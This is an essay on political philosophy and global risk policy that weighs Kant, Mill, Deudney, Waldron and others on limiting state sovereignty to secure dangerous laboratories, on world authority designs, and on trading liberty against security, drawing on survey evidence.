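Kant thought states have a duty to join a voluntary league, even though nobody may force them to. He imagined a congress where states would bring their disputes for arbitration. With fewer wars, they would have more money for education and more chance to develop free institutions, until their peoples eventually chose a world federation for themselves. He once guessed that this would take thousands of years, but people worried about engineered pandemics would want protection sooner.

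The writer Friedrich Gentz objected in 1800 that states would keep such an agreement only as long as they would have stayed at peace without it. Kleingeld replies that a permanent place to negotiate can still prevent, postpone or shorten some wars. This is plausible when both sides want to avoid or end a war, but mediation will do little when a government sees no problem to discuss.

*Institutionalising Kant's Political Philosophy* (Ulas, 2021) sets out a stricter argument by the philosopher Katrin Flikschuh. She holds that sovereignty is part of what makes a state the kind of moral agent it is, so a state should not surrender it to a world government even voluntarily. In her view, being this kind of agent also obliges a state to cooperate with other states, but they may not force it to.

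Ulas thinks that this debate has neglected Kant's views on foreigners. Kant held that a country may turn visitors away, which meant that Europeans had no right to seize land from peoples who did not want them. But he added that a country may refuse a visitor only if doing so will not destroy them. Ulas reads this condition as a modest right of asylum, though some scholars disagree. If this reading is right, Kant himself limited a state's freedom to decide when outsiders' lives depended on the decision. A government that stores a deadly virus carelessly does more than one that turns people away from safety, because it creates the danger itself.

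### The argument from harm

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that society may use its power over a person against his will only to prevent harm to others. Applied to states, the same principle would let each run its own affairs but not endanger its neighbours' lives. A famous precedent concerns a smelter in the Canadian town of Trail, whose fumes damaged farms across the border in the United States. In 1941 an international tribunal ruled that no state has the right to let fumes from its territory cause serious injury in another state. But Canada had agreed to the arbitration, so the case is better evidence that states have this duty than that it may be enforced on them without their consent.

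People in other countries are also entitled to govern themselves. A government that leaves a laboratory unguarded decides how much danger they must live with, and they cannot vote it out. If it is wrong for outsiders to make decisions for a people, it seems wrong for a government to make this decision for people abroad.

A laboratory that has never leaked has harmed nobody, though it creates a risk. So does every country that keeps its airports open during an outbreak or runs a nuclear power station. If any risk justified interference, little would remain of sovereignty. The argument for interference therefore needs a threshold, and somebody has to judge when a state has crossed it.

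*What if states don't listen?*, an essay for a contest inviting criticism of the effective altruism movement, applies this kind of argument to existential risks. A government may fail to act because it does not understand the danger, lacks the means, has too little to gain or refuses. The essay argues that the movement has worked on the first three problems but almost entirely ignored refusal, and that many plans for reducing existential risk are "completely unworkable" without some limit on state sovereignty.

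The proposed remedies fall well short of a world government. They include a United Nations unit that could send investigators anywhere in the world, a procedure for the Secretary-General to recommend sanctions to the Security Council, and a "Universal Declaration against Extinction" that would make states responsible for reckless technological development on their territory. States accepted rules about war and human rights after 1945 without creating a world government, and the author hopes they could do so again.

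### A state that will not secure its laboratories

Suppose a government keeps an engineered virus in poorly guarded laboratories. It has no plans to use the virus, but it refuses to improve the buildings or let inspectors in. Others ask much less of this government than of Bostrom's "delinquent" state, since they don't ask it to monitor its citizens. Neither Kant nor Mill wrote about such a case, but their arguments suggest roughly the following limits.

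| Danger and evidence | Kant's argument, as Kleingeld reads it | The argument from harm |
|---|---|---|
| Small danger, or weak evidence | Persuasion, money and technical help | The same |
| Serious danger, good evidence | Refusal to trade, but no forced membership of a federation | Sanctions until the government admits inspectors |
| Mass death likely within months, strong evidence | At most, force in self-defence against the laboratories | Force, if it would probably save more lives than it cost |

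Persuasion is the obvious place to start, and what looks like refusal is sometimes a dispute about terms. *What if states don't listen?* gives the example of Indonesia, which had 116 human cases of H5N1 bird flu between July 2005 and December 2007, 81 per cent of them fatal. The government stopped sharing virus samples with foreign laboratories because foreign companies could use the samples to make vaccines that most Indonesians could not afford. Withholding the samples could have put the whole region at risk. In 2011 the members of the World Health Organization agreed on a system in which companies that use shared flu samples give vaccines or other benefits in return. Money can also help. The United States paid to dismantle a former Soviet anthrax factory in Kazakhstan, with the Kazakh government's consent.

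Trade sanctions put more pressure on the government but are easier to reconcile with self-rule than force is. Kant thought a people could refuse to deal with foreigners, so other countries may presumably refuse to sell this one laboratory equipment. If the Security Council imposed the sanctions, the state would also have consented in a sense, because it agreed to carry out the Council's decisions when it joined the United Nations. A blockade that left its people without food or medicine would be much harder to defend. They may have had no say in the policy, and their deaths would be the kind of direct harm that sanctions were supposed to prevent.

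Sanctions may also fail. In 1965 Pakistan's foreign minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, said that if India built a nuclear bomb, Pakistanis would "eat grass or leaves" to get one. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, despite the threat of American sanctions, and kept them after the United States imposed the sanctions. A government has less reason to make such sacrifices over poorly secured laboratories than over a bomb, so pressure may work better here. But broad sanctions could leave it without the money to repair the laboratories.

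Rawls's principles give little support for using force in this case. He allowed war in self-defence against aggressive states, and intervention against grave violations of human rights, but this government is only careless. Kant accepted in 1797 that, where states share no common law, one may strike first at a neighbour that is preparing for war. It is uncertain whether he would have said the same about negligence. Even if he had, removing a virus would not entitle the attackers to choose the country's government or make it join a federation.

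The argument from harm is more permissive, but attacking a laboratory could itself release the virus. Suppose a leak would kill 10 million people and has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, so that waiting costs an expected 100,000 lives a year. Suppose also that an invasion would kill 200,000 people and have a 5 per cent chance of causing a leak. The expected cost of invading is then

200,000 + 0.05 × 10,000,000 = 700,000 lives,

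or about as much as seven years of waiting. If there is only an even chance that the virus is there at all, waiting costs 50,000 expected lives a year and invading costs 450,000, because the war kills people either way. Invading now costs as much as nine years of waiting. So force is a mistake if persuasion or sanctions would probably succeed sooner.

The answer changes if the danger is much greater. If a leak would kill a billion people and had a 10 per cent chance of happening each year, waiting would lead to an expected 100 million deaths a year, and invading to about 50 million in all. Force would then be the lesser evil unless the government was likely to give way within about six months.

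Governments rarely know such numbers. In 2003 the United States told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, but inspectors found none after the invasion. The mistake is a good argument for the investigators that *What if states don't listen?* proposes, because a government that wants a war should not be the only judge of the evidence for it.

The Iraq case also raises the postcolonial objection again, since nobody would invade the United States or Russia over a badly run laboratory. The essay's author, who comes from a country that has suffered from American intervention, takes this seriously but argues that selective justice is better than none when the danger is extinction. The author hopes that great powers can learn to accept common rules, and notes that the United States has lost nearly half its cases at the World Trade Organization and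 generally respected the rulings. But the United States blocked the appointment of new judges to the organisation's appeals body, and by the end of 2019 that body could no longer hear cases.

Selective enforcement would help only a little if most of the danger was in powerful countries. Suppose ten laboratories hold the virus, each with a 1 per cent chance of a leak every year, and eight of them are in countries too strong to coerce. Making the other two perfectly safe would lower the yearly chance of at least one leak from 9.6 to 7.7 per cent. That reduction is still worth having, but governments that resent the double standard might stop sharing virus samples, as Indonesia did, or delay reporting their next outbreak.

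## Limited world authority with divided powers

A common rule on laboratory safety would protect people better if it also bound countries too strong to coerce. An authority stronger than any of those countries could enforce the rule on them, but it might also oppress everyone. The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks strong countries could bind one another instead, without an authority above them.

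### Deudney's "negarchy"

International relations scholars usually recognise two ways of arranging power between states: anarchy, in which nobody stands above them, and hierarchy, in which somebody gives orders and the rest obey. In *The Philadelphian system* (1995), Deudney adds a third, "negarchy", in which the parties keep order by restraining one another.

Suppose two rival nuclear powers store their warheads far from their missiles, and each posts inspectors at the other's stores. Neither can prepare an attack without the other noticing, so neither needs to strike first out of fear. Each gives up some independence, but neither takes orders from the other. Deudney wants strong institutions to run this kind of arms control for the whole world.

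Deudney rejects a world state because he worries both that people can die in wars between states and that their own governments can kill them. According to Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Deudney thinks a world state would reduce the first danger by making the second inescapable, and so would not make people secure.

Deudney wants restraints on a world scale because of changes in technology. Takashi Inoguchi (2008) explains in a review of Deudney's book *Bounding Power* that geography or primitive weapons may restrain violence without anyone planning it. A mountain range, for example, can stop an army. When weapons improve enough to overcome such obstacles, people have to build restraints themselves. States have also grown larger as weapons became more destructive. The Second World War overwhelmed countries the size of France, and long-range nuclear missiles then made even the United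 States and the Soviet Union too small to protect their people. According to Princeton University Press' summary of the book, Deudney concludes that political liberty "cannot survive without new types of global unions".

He expects such a union to need much less power than a national government. States keep large armies partly because they have foreign enemies, and a union of all humanity would have none. But the union might still face rebels like those Einstein wanted to deter.

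### The early United States

Deudney's model is the American Union from 1787 to 1861. Its founders feared both wars between the states and despotism. They created a central government for defence and foreign affairs, but let the states keep their militias, so the central government had no monopoly of legitimate violence. Congress had the power to declare war. Every state had an equal vote in the Senate, which James Madison described as a way to preserve the states' remaining sovereignty.

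Madison also estimated, in *Federalist* No. 46, that the country could support a standing army of at most 25,000 to 30,000 men. Nearly half a million armed citizens in the state militias could oppose it, or at least 16 for every soldier. He concluded that people would be safe from the central government even if a tyrant took it over.

But a militia that is free to disobey a tyrant can also disobey a lawful government. When indebted farmers in western Massachusetts rebelled in 1786, the state militia would not suppress them, and this alarmed many Americans into supporting a stronger Union.

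The restraints on the federal government also protected slavery. By 1860 there were about 4 million slaves in the United States, and a stronger federal government might have freed many of them sooner. Deudney quotes Senator John C. Calhoun on the importance of the power to stop a government from acting, which Calhoun wanted the slave states to have.

The Civil War ended the Philadelphian system after about seven decades and killed at least 620,000 soldiers. A similar breakdown of a world union might lead to nuclear war. The American states also had unusual advantages, including a common language and a recent victory as allies, and none of them could destroy another within hours. In *The Philadelphian System and International Federalism*, Marquis and Coyne reject the idea that the world could successfully copy the system. The Union shows that an arrangement between anarchy and a unified state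 can last a long time, but it is weak evidence that great powers could sustain one today.

### Power that people can contest

If freedom is non-domination, how much power an international body has matters less than whether people can challenge it and take the power back. For example, a health agency might be able to inspect laboratories, close airports and order vaccines, but any country could appeal to an independent court, and the agency would lose its powers every five years unless two-thirds of its members renewed them. A second agency might only be able to inspect laboratories, but it would be permanent and nobody could appeal. The second agency would dominate its members more, even though it would have less power.

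Countries could take power back from the agency either by leaving individually or by acting together to remove its powers. If each country may leave whenever it likes, the agency has to treat its members well, but a government can also leave just before doing what the agency forbids. Allowing only joint removal prevents this, but a minority that the agency mistreats would then have to persuade the majority to help, so it would badly need the court.

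Republican philosophers disagree about whether they could ever accept a world state. Deudney's position implies that they could not, because a government that held all the world's heavy weapons would dominate people even if it behaved perfectly. Voters could try to dismiss it, but nobody could force it to give up power. Deudney cites John Locke's remark that one man who commands 100,000 others is more dangerous than 100,000 men acting separately.

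However, national governments also have far more weapons than their citizens, and republicans think elections and courts can control those governments. The philosopher Nancy Kokaz argues that republicans therefore cannot simply dismiss a global republic, which might protect local communities from global capitalism. Her opponents have to explain why the same checks would fail globally. Their best reason is that victims of a national tyrant can sometimes flee or get help from abroad.

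Philip Pettit rejects a world state because he thinks it is infeasible. He is less afraid of international agencies than of powerful states, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He would like more international forums in which governments must give reasons that others can accept, and more alliances among weak states.

Another republican, James Bohman, points out that leaving power with states does not end domination either. He compares separate democracies to "a thousand tiny fortresses" whose citizens dominate everyone outside. Even a democratic country dominates its neighbours in this way if it endangers them with a carelessly run laboratory. A limited world authority would have some power over every country, but it could still reduce domination overall if it gave those neighbours a way to object.

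### A federation or a network?

In *World Peace Through World Law* (1958), the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn rewrote the United Nations Charter to turn the organisation into a federation. Its listed powers covered little beyond preventing war, and member states kept all the others. Countries would disarm completely, in stages and under inspection. A world police force of several hundred thousand would then keep the peace, and no country could supply more than a small share of its members. Seats in the General Assembly would depend on population, up to a limit for the largest countries.

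Clark and Sohn also divided control over nuclear weapons. The police force would normally have none. A separate agency would hold some, and could release them only if the Assembly declared that someone had used such weapons or was about to. A general who wanted to seize power would need help from outside his command. But if he got it, the members would have no armies to resist him, so the plan lacked the protection Madison considered decisive.

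Anne-Marie Slaughter, an international lawyer, wanted to avoid a central authority. In *A New World Order* (2004), she observed that regulators and judges from different countries already work together directly in networks, and argued that these networks could govern much of what crosses borders. Her examples include the Basel Committee, in which central bankers and bank supervisors agree on common standards. The committee has no legal power over any country, but more than 100 countries adopted its 1988 rule on how much capital banks must hold.

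Networks of this kind do not dominate anyone by force, because each country must implement the rules itself. They can still weaken democratic control, since officials may settle the details among themselves before any parliament sees them.

The political scientist Thomas Weiss argued in 2009 that networks are too weak for problems that threaten people's lives, because they cannot compel anybody. He thought that scholars who studied networks had stopped asking what stronger institutions the world might need. His objection is convincing when a government refuses to cooperate, since the officials in Slaughter's networks could share methods for securing dangerous viruses but could not make a hostile government use them. The objection is less convincing for a weakest-link problem in which governments are willing to cooperate but do not trust one another, because officials who regularly visit one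 another's laboratories could provide much of the reassurance that governments need.

Thomas Pogge proposes splitting sovereignty between several levels. A world government would have the final say on some matters and the means to enforce its laws, while states would keep the final say on others. Iris Marion Young would create separate global regimes for seven areas, including peace and security, the environment, and trade and finance, and leave most everyday government to local communities. William Scheuerman objects that some proposals for global institutions reproduce much of a world state without calling it one.

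Most of these designs rely on subsidiarity, the principle that a decision belongs at the lowest level able to make it effectively. For example, a global body might decide how securely laboratories must store a virus, while a city decides where to build them. But somebody must judge which level can act effectively, and if the central body does, it will tend to conclude that it is needed. In the European Union, national parliaments can object that a proposed law breaks the principle. If enough of them do, the European Commission must reconsider the proposal, but it doesn't have to change or withdraw it. In 2013 enough parliaments objected to a plan for a European public prosecutor, but the Commission went ahead with it.

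### What the popes have asked for

The Catholic Church has long taught subsidiarity, and two popes have combined it with a call for a world authority. In the encyclical *Pacem in Terris* (1963), published six months after the Cuban missile crisis, John XXIII wrote that some problems were too large for any state and that the moral order therefore required a public authority with worldwide reach. He added that the authority must rest on the consent of all nations and must not take over the functions of states.

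Benedict XVI was more specific in *Caritas in Veritate* (2009), where he called for a "true world political authority" under law, with effective power to provide security and protect rights. He wanted it to bring about disarmament, manage the global economy and regulate migration, among other things. He also warned that global governance needed several levels to avoid becoming tyrannical. Giving the authority so many tasks is in tension with the principle that it should leave as much as possible to others.

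In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical mainly about artificial intelligence, Pope Leo XIV (2026) makes modest demands of international institutions, although Peter Thiel has reportedly put him among the Antichrist's helpers. Leo writes that higher authorities must not supplant families, local communities and the organisations between them and the state, and that decisions should be made as close as possible to the people they affect. He applies this to technology companies as well as governments, because a few companies now set many of the conditions of everyday life. He wants states and transnational institutions to ensure fair rules, with independent checks and ways for people to seek redress.

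Leo invites people to think of "more effective international institutions" that protect the global common good without compromising the legitimate diversity of nations. He says international organisations, particularly the United Nations, are essential but need profound reforms. He also wants a shared international framework to curb the arms race in new technology. He calls the treaty banning nuclear weapons an important step but fears it will remain largely symbolic because the major nuclear powers have not joined.

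In these passages Leo endorses cooperation and stronger institutions but leaves open how much power those institutions should have. He does not repeat Benedict's call for a world political authority, or ask for a world police force or any body that could overrule a state by majority vote. Both Slaughter and a cautious federalist could therefore agree with him.

Leo illustrates subsidiarity with the biblical story of Nehemiah, who rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem by giving each family a section. He contrasts this with the single plan of the Tower of Babel. The example fits global risks, perhaps better than he intended, because a city wall protects people only as well as its weakest section. Even if every family builds its own part, somebody has to check the whole wall for gaps.

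### Does the design change public support?

Opponents and supporters of world government have both tended to assume that the public is against it. Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, tested this assumption by surveying about 42,000 people in 17 countries with 54 per cent of the world's population. They ran the main surveys between 2018 and 2021 and chose or weighted respondents to match each country's population on characteristics such as age, sex and region.

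Each person read one randomly chosen description of a world government and rated it on a six-point scale with no neutral option. One description gave no details. Another described a democratic government in which people worldwide would have a say through elections or in other ways. A third gave it "the right and the power" to deal with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, while national governments kept control of everything else. A fourth combined the democratic and limited versions, and others mentioned the COVID-19 pandemic as the global issue.

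| Description of the world government | Support, each country counting equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Limited to global issues such as COVID-19 | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues such as COVID-19 | 72% | 74% |

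The pandemic versions appeared only in the last round, which covered ten countries, so their results are not strictly comparable with the rest.

With countries weighted equally, describing the world government as democratic raised support by 19 percentage points, describing its powers as limited raised it by 18, and doing both raised it by only 21. Perhaps either description is enough to reassure most of the people who can be reassured. The experiment cannot show how much people care about subsidiarity itself, because the description of the limited government included action on popular causes as well as national control of other matters.

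The combined version won a majority everywhere except the United States, where 55 per cent opposed it and 70 per cent opposed a world government described without details. Support was also fairly low in Russia (56 per cent) and Argentina (58 per cent), but it was between 75 and 82 per cent in seven countries as different as Egypt, South Korea and Hungary. In China about 71 per cent were in favour, but only 6 per cent strongly. Support was generally higher in countries that were more populous, poorer, less free or less powerful. Ghassim and Pauli suggest that people in weaker countries hope for a more equal say, while people in stronger ones fear losing their advantage.

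Because respondents were randomly assigned descriptions, these results are good evidence that the details matter to people. They are much weaker evidence that people would vote for a world government, since the descriptions mentioned its benefits but no taxes, and respondents did not hear the case against it. In other surveys, majorities of Americans have supported a "global democracy" with a world parliament and government, so the wording can change whether a majority is in favour. There may also be little demand for reform. In *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit*, which draws on surveys in 17 countries, Ghassim found that most people do not see global governance as highly undemocratic.

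The United States is the country least enthusiastic about a limited world authority, and it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. Such an authority could start monitoring diseases without American voters' approval, but it would need that approval to start nuclear disarmament.

### Who could restrain the authority?

A body strong enough to take nuclear weapons away from the United States, Russia and China might also be strong enough to rule them. The historian Campbell Craig thinks Deudney cannot avoid this problem. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, and even a few can decide a war, so no great power will give up its own unless it is certain the others have done the same. In 1946 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating would not be good enough. The world now has roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, so if inspectors found 99 per cent of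 them, about 120 would remain.

Craig argues that only an authority with a monopoly of nuclear weapons could give governments the certainty they want. Such an authority would stand above its members, which is the hierarchy Deudney hoped to avoid. Madison's militias could resist the federal army because they outnumbered it and kept their guns, but countries that had given up their nuclear weapons could not resist an authority that kept some.

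Craig's other objection is about who would run the system. Deudney wants it to be liberal, and Craig thinks only the United States has the power to set up such a system. Stalin expected an American-dominated agency in 1946 and would never have accepted it, and Russia and China would presumably refuse for the same reason today. Deudney could wait for them to become liberal democracies, but this may never happen. The United States could instead try to gain such a large nuclear advantage that they had to submit, but that would risk the war Deudney wants to prevent. Inoguchi admires Deudney's book but complains that it does not make clear how the world would arrive at such a government or how nuclear states could be persuaded to disarm.

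Craig himself proposes a world state that the great powers, including those that are not liberal, agree on as a compromise. This is hardly easier to achieve, and he leaves the danger of tyranny for others to solve. He may also differ less from Deudney than it seems, because he takes his definition of a world state from Alexander Wendt, who thinks a world state could keep national armies and need not have a single leader.

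Dividing control can make an authority safer without making it useless. Suppose three bodies vote independently on whether the authority may use force. Each has a 10 per cent chance of approving an abuse and a 90 per cent chance of approving a justified action.

| Rule for using force | Chance of approving an abuse | Chance of approving a justified action |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 10% | 90% |
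| All three must approve | 0.1% | 73% |
| Any two must approve | 2.8% | 97% |

Requiring all three bodies to agree almost eliminates abuse, but the authority then fails to act in more than a quarter of the cases where it should. Requiring any two to agree leads to both less abuse and fewer failures to act than relying on a single body. This result depends on the bodies being independent, because a great power that controls two of them can decide alone.

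Votes also do not help if the people with the weapons ignore them. In *The Abolition* (1984), Jonathan Schell suggested a check that would not depend on votes. Countries would give up their nuclear weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them within weeks. A country that cheated would have only a short advantage, and so would a world authority that turned on its members. The scattered plants of the Atomic Development Authority would have been a similar safeguard. In a crisis, however, every country would have a reason to start rebuilding before the others did.

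Great powers could probably restrain a world authority that inspected them and relied on their forces to punish violations. Such an authority might succeed against a single state that most of the others opposed. It could not disarm a great power determined to keep its weapons, and an authority that could do so would be very hard to restrain.

Pathogens may be easier to control in this way. No great power's survival depends on keeping a badly guarded virus, so governments could accept inspections without first demanding near-certainty that everyone else was complying. But mutual restraint works only between parties that can watch and restrain each other, and a person with a home laboratory is not a party to any agreement between states. Each government would still have to police its own people, and the union could only check whether it was doing so.

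## Whether liberty and security are really traded against each other

When a government polices its people more closely, it seems to trade some of their freedom for safety. Bostrom's neck cameras are an extreme case. Some writers accept that the trade is real and argue only about how much freedom to give up, while others think it is misleading to call it a trade. Lawyers and philosophers argued about this most after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so most of their examples come from counter-terrorism.

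### The trade-off frontier

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defended trading liberty for security in their book *Terror in the Balance*. In *Online Symposium* (2007), they divide their argument into two claims. The first, the trade-off thesis, is that rights are not absolute and that governments routinely trade them against other things people care about, such as security. The second is that courts and legislatures should defer to the executive in emergencies. Someone can accept the first claim and still want courts to review the executive strictly.

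Posner and Vermeule place policies on a graph, with liberty on one axis and security on the other. The trade-off frontier is the set of policies from which a government cannot increase either good without reducing the other. If a policy lies below the frontier, some other policy would provide more of both.

Suppose a country of 50 million people wants to prevent the release of an engineered virus and has three options.

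| Policy | People the state monitors | Yearly chance of a release |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect laboratories | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| Inspect laboratories and check everyone who orders DNA | 1 million | 0.2% |
| Read everyone's messages | 50 million | 0.5% |

Reading everyone's messages leaves people both less free and less safe than either alternative would, perhaps because the police waste their time on false leads. Choosing between the other two policies does involve a trade-off, because adding checks on DNA orders to the laboratory inspections halves the risk but requires the state to monitor 990,000 more people.

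The frontier does not show which of these two policies is better, because that depends on what the people concerned value, as Blackman (2011) explains in *The Social Cost Frontier*, and on what counts as liberty. The table counts people monitored, which is a measure of interference rather than domination. If officials could check any buyer at will, while a court controlled who read the messages, checking DNA orders might leave people more dominated than reading their messages would. Checking orders would then no longer be better on both counts.

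Posner and Vermeule think that advanced democracies rarely overlook a chance to improve liberty or security without reducing the other. They argue that civil-liberties groups and pro-security groups would unite against a policy that was bad for both, and that this seldom happens. Macdonald (2009), in *The Unbalanced Imagery of Anti-Terrorism Policy*, disagrees. After 2001 the British government could detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely without trial, but not British ones. In 2004 the country's highest court ruled against this power, reasoning that if the government could manage without locking up dangerous citizens, it could do the same with dangerous foreigners. Macdonald suggests that ministers keep such restrictions because they fear being blamed if they lift them and an attack follows.

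Another of his examples is port security. About nine million shipping containers entered the United States in 2004, and officials inspected only 5 per cent of them. The main cost of more inspections would have been money, which is on neither axis of the graph. Vermeule accepts that spending more on security can move the frontier. A government that says it must choose between liberty and security may therefore just be unwilling to pay for both.

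The frontier also need not be a smooth curve. The blog post *On trading off security and liberty* (2011) notes that a drastic loss of liberty might bring only a modest gain in security at some points on the frontier. It also questions whether anyone can usually tell if a policy is on the frontier.

### Waldron's objections

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron criticised the idea of balancing liberty against security in a 2003 article, which Meisels (2005) summarises in *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty*.

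Waldron asks who loses liberty and who gains security. In the United States, the new powers of arrest and wiretapping already affected foreign residents more than citizens, and he expected further restrictions to fall mainly on Arabs. A majority that supports such measures gives up little of its own freedom. Luban (2014), in *Eight fallacies about liberty and security*, says that exchanging someone else's rights for your own security isn't a trade-off at all. A graph of everyone's combined liberty doesn't show how the losses are distributed. If the police detain 1,000 innocent people in a country of 50 million, total liberty barely changes, but those 1,000 may be held for years.

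Waldron also wants evidence that a measure makes people substantially safer, not just that it calms an angry public or shows that the government is doing something. Macdonald adds that a measure may increase security in one way and reduce it in another. For example, surveillance may alienate the communities whose tips the police need. In 2005 a British opposition politician warned that each known terrorist the government confined might lead to ten unknown ones. The figure was a guess, but even two new terrorists for each one confined would leave people less free and less safe.

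Another worry is that taking liberty from people gives the state power it may abuse. *Online Symposium* answers that people have always had to trust presidents with dangerous powers, such as command of the army, and that elections, political competition and some public scrutiny restrain them. Opinio Juris' *Is the Empirical Irrelevant?* (2007) replies that what matters is whether the sitting president serves the whole country and is as willing to restore liberty after an emergency as to restrict it during one. The *Online Symposium* argument is also much weaker for a world authority, which might have no elections and would have no rival governments.

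Waldron's most philosophical objection is that people may not be entitled to weigh rights in this way. John Rawls gave basic liberties priority over other social benefits. Ronald Dworkin called rights "trumps", and Robert Nozick treated them as limits on what anyone may do, however good the goal. On such views, the main justification for overriding a right is protecting other people's rights. Security may be a right too, but then the government has to explain why one person's right should yield to another's, and a larger total of security is not a sufficient reason.

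Global catastrophes are the hardest case for this objection. Nozick himself left open whether people may violate rights to avert a "catastrophic moral horror". A pandemic that killed a billion people would surely qualify, but it is much less clear that a one-in-a-million chance of one would. If it did, the exception would permit almost any surveillance measure, because almost all of them have some tiny chance of preventing a disaster.

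### Security as a condition of liberty

In *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)* (2009), Waldron asks whether people can enjoy rights at all without security, a question he did not directly discuss in 2003. If rights are worth nothing without security, it makes no sense to accept more danger bravely for their sake. Waldron draws on the philosopher Henry Shue, who called a right basic if people cannot enjoy any other right without it. The right to vote, for example, is of little use to a woman if armed men beat everyone who approaches the polling station.

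Shue's argument is a strong reason to provide a basic level of security, but it only weakly supports measures beyond that. In 2019 people could vote, travel and worship even though a pandemic was possible. Shue also counted freedom of movement and political participation as basic rights, so his argument cannot easily justify giving them up for more security.

Security may also mean more than staying alive. In *Safety and security*, Waldron argues that people who survive by cowering in sealed rooms are not secure, because they cannot carry on with their careers, families and plans. People need some assurance that they will be safe tomorrow, and they want to live without fear. He admits that treating freedom from fear as part of security is morally awkward, since some people might stop being afraid only if the government imprisoned every young Muslim man in their city. But if he is right, a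 very strict lockdown or a frightening police force reduces security as well as liberty.

Wittes (2011), in *Against a Crude Balance*, calls the relationship between liberty and security a "hostile symbiosis", in which each depends on the other but can also threaten it. He argues that some surveillance makes people freer. For instance, a police patrol in a dangerous park watches everyone who walks there, but may be the reason anyone dares to walk there at night.

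### Does the thesis survive?

Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, argues that none of the criticisms undermines the tradeoff thesis. Some critics redefine security as part of liberty, or liberty as part of security. Others point out that many current policies are not on the frontier, meaning that changing them could increase security or liberty without reducing the other. Vermeule considers both points entirely consistent with the thesis, and adds that nobody has proposed a clear alternative to it.

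Vermeule is right that redefining liberty to include security does not remove the trade-off. If protection from attackers is a kind of liberty, a neck camera may still give people more of that liberty and less freedom from officials. But the trade-off thesis survives partly because it is so weak. Any set of policies includes at least one that no other policy beats on both liberty and security, and these unbeaten policies make up the frontier. Blackman reports that Vermeule does not offer the frontier as an empirical claim about security policy. The thesis therefore cannot show that any real surveillance programme is on the frontier or worth the freedom it takes away, and it does not answer Waldron's question about who bears the burden.

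The political theorist Mark Neocleous rejects the idea of balance for a different reason. In *Security, Liberty and the Myth of Balance* (2007), he argues that liberals have always cared most about security, and that talk of balance hides this. He thinks liberals therefore cannot resist demands for more security, and that people should question the idea of security itself. John Locke, the seventeenth-century founder of liberalism, offers some support for this history. Locke thought rulers could act outside the law, and sometimes against it, for the public good, but he also thought people could resist a ruler who abused this power. Even if liberals do put security first, liberty and security can still conflict, so Neocleous may only have explained why liberty so often loses.

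### What changes at world level

According to Posner and Vermeule, the best point on the frontier depends on the values of the people in "the relevant society". For global risks, it is unclear which society that is. Suppose inspectors close the riskiest laboratories in a country of 10 million people, making all of the world's 8 billion people a little safer. More than 99.8 per cent of those who benefit live abroad, while the country's scientists lose their work. A world majority might vote for this, but Luban's objection would then apply to a whole people.

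The objection is weaker if the country was already endangering others. The countries that benefit can also pay for the lost jobs, but it is harder to compensate people for a lost right, such as privacy.

Such a country may also lose some self-government, which is different from its citizens' personal liberty. People who oppose security measures often quote Benjamin Franklin's remark that those who give up essential liberty for a little temporary safety deserve neither. Wittes explains that Franklin was writing in 1755 about the Pennsylvania Assembly's right to tax the land of the colony's ruling family to pay for defence against French and Indian attacks. Franklin meant the liberty of collective self-government, which he wanted the Assembly to use to make people safer. A global policy can therefore involve three goods (personal liberty, self-government and security), but the graph shows only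 two.

Future generations have no say in how people today trade liberty against security. People alive today might refuse to pay for precautions and leave their descendants to face the danger. They might also protect themselves by creating an authority that their descendants cannot remove. An authority that expired unless its members renewed it would let later generations decide whether to keep it, but only if humanity survived that long.

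The frontier is also much harder to find when the disasters have never happened. Suppose a surveillance system would cut the yearly chance of a global catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. The chance of 50 years without a catastrophe is then

0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 90 per cent without the system, and 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 95 per cent with it.

Fifty quiet years would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the system worked. The record would have to stay quiet for about 3,000 years to be 20 times as likely with a working system as with a useless one. Governments can learn something from laboratory accidents and smaller outbreaks, but these are indirect evidence. Losses of liberty are usually easier to observe, at least when the surveillance is not secret. This is a reason to begin with measures that restrict liberty only slightly, but not to assume that stricter ones are useless.

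### What people say they will give up

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers ask people about such choices during a real global emergency. For *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2023) collected about 550,000 survey responses in 15 countries. Most came from an online survey of about 1,000 people per week in each of 13 countries, which ran from March 2020 to January 2021. In March and April 2020, 13,352 people in seven countries, including China and South Korea, answered a longer questionnaire.

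Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that they were willing to sacrifice their own rights and freedoms during such a crisis to protect the health and well-being of society. Alsan and colleagues counted anyone who answered 6 or higher as willing. At the start of the pandemic, 77 per cent were willing on average. The share ranged from 42 per cent in Japan to 83 per cent in China, and was about 61 per cent in the United States. People were less willing to give up specific rights. Over the whole weekly survey, about 61 per cent would let the government control the media, and about 57 per cent would relax privacy protections or suspend democratic procedures.

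Poorer people were less willing to give up rights. In the longer survey, the share willing to do so was 14 percentage points lower in the bottom quarter of incomes than in the top quarter. It was 7 points lower among people without a college degree than among those with one, and 8 points lower among Black Americans than among white Americans. In the weekly survey, the income gap persisted throughout in every country except Spain. The gap remained when the researchers compared people with similar health worries, so lower concern about the disease does not fully explain it. Alsan and colleagues suggest that Black Americans value these rights more because they struggled for them for so long and have few other ways to gain political power. South Koreans who had fled the North, or whose close relatives had, were also much less willing than other South Koreans. These results support Waldron's concern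 about who loses liberty, since people with more reason to fear the state's power were less willing to extend it.

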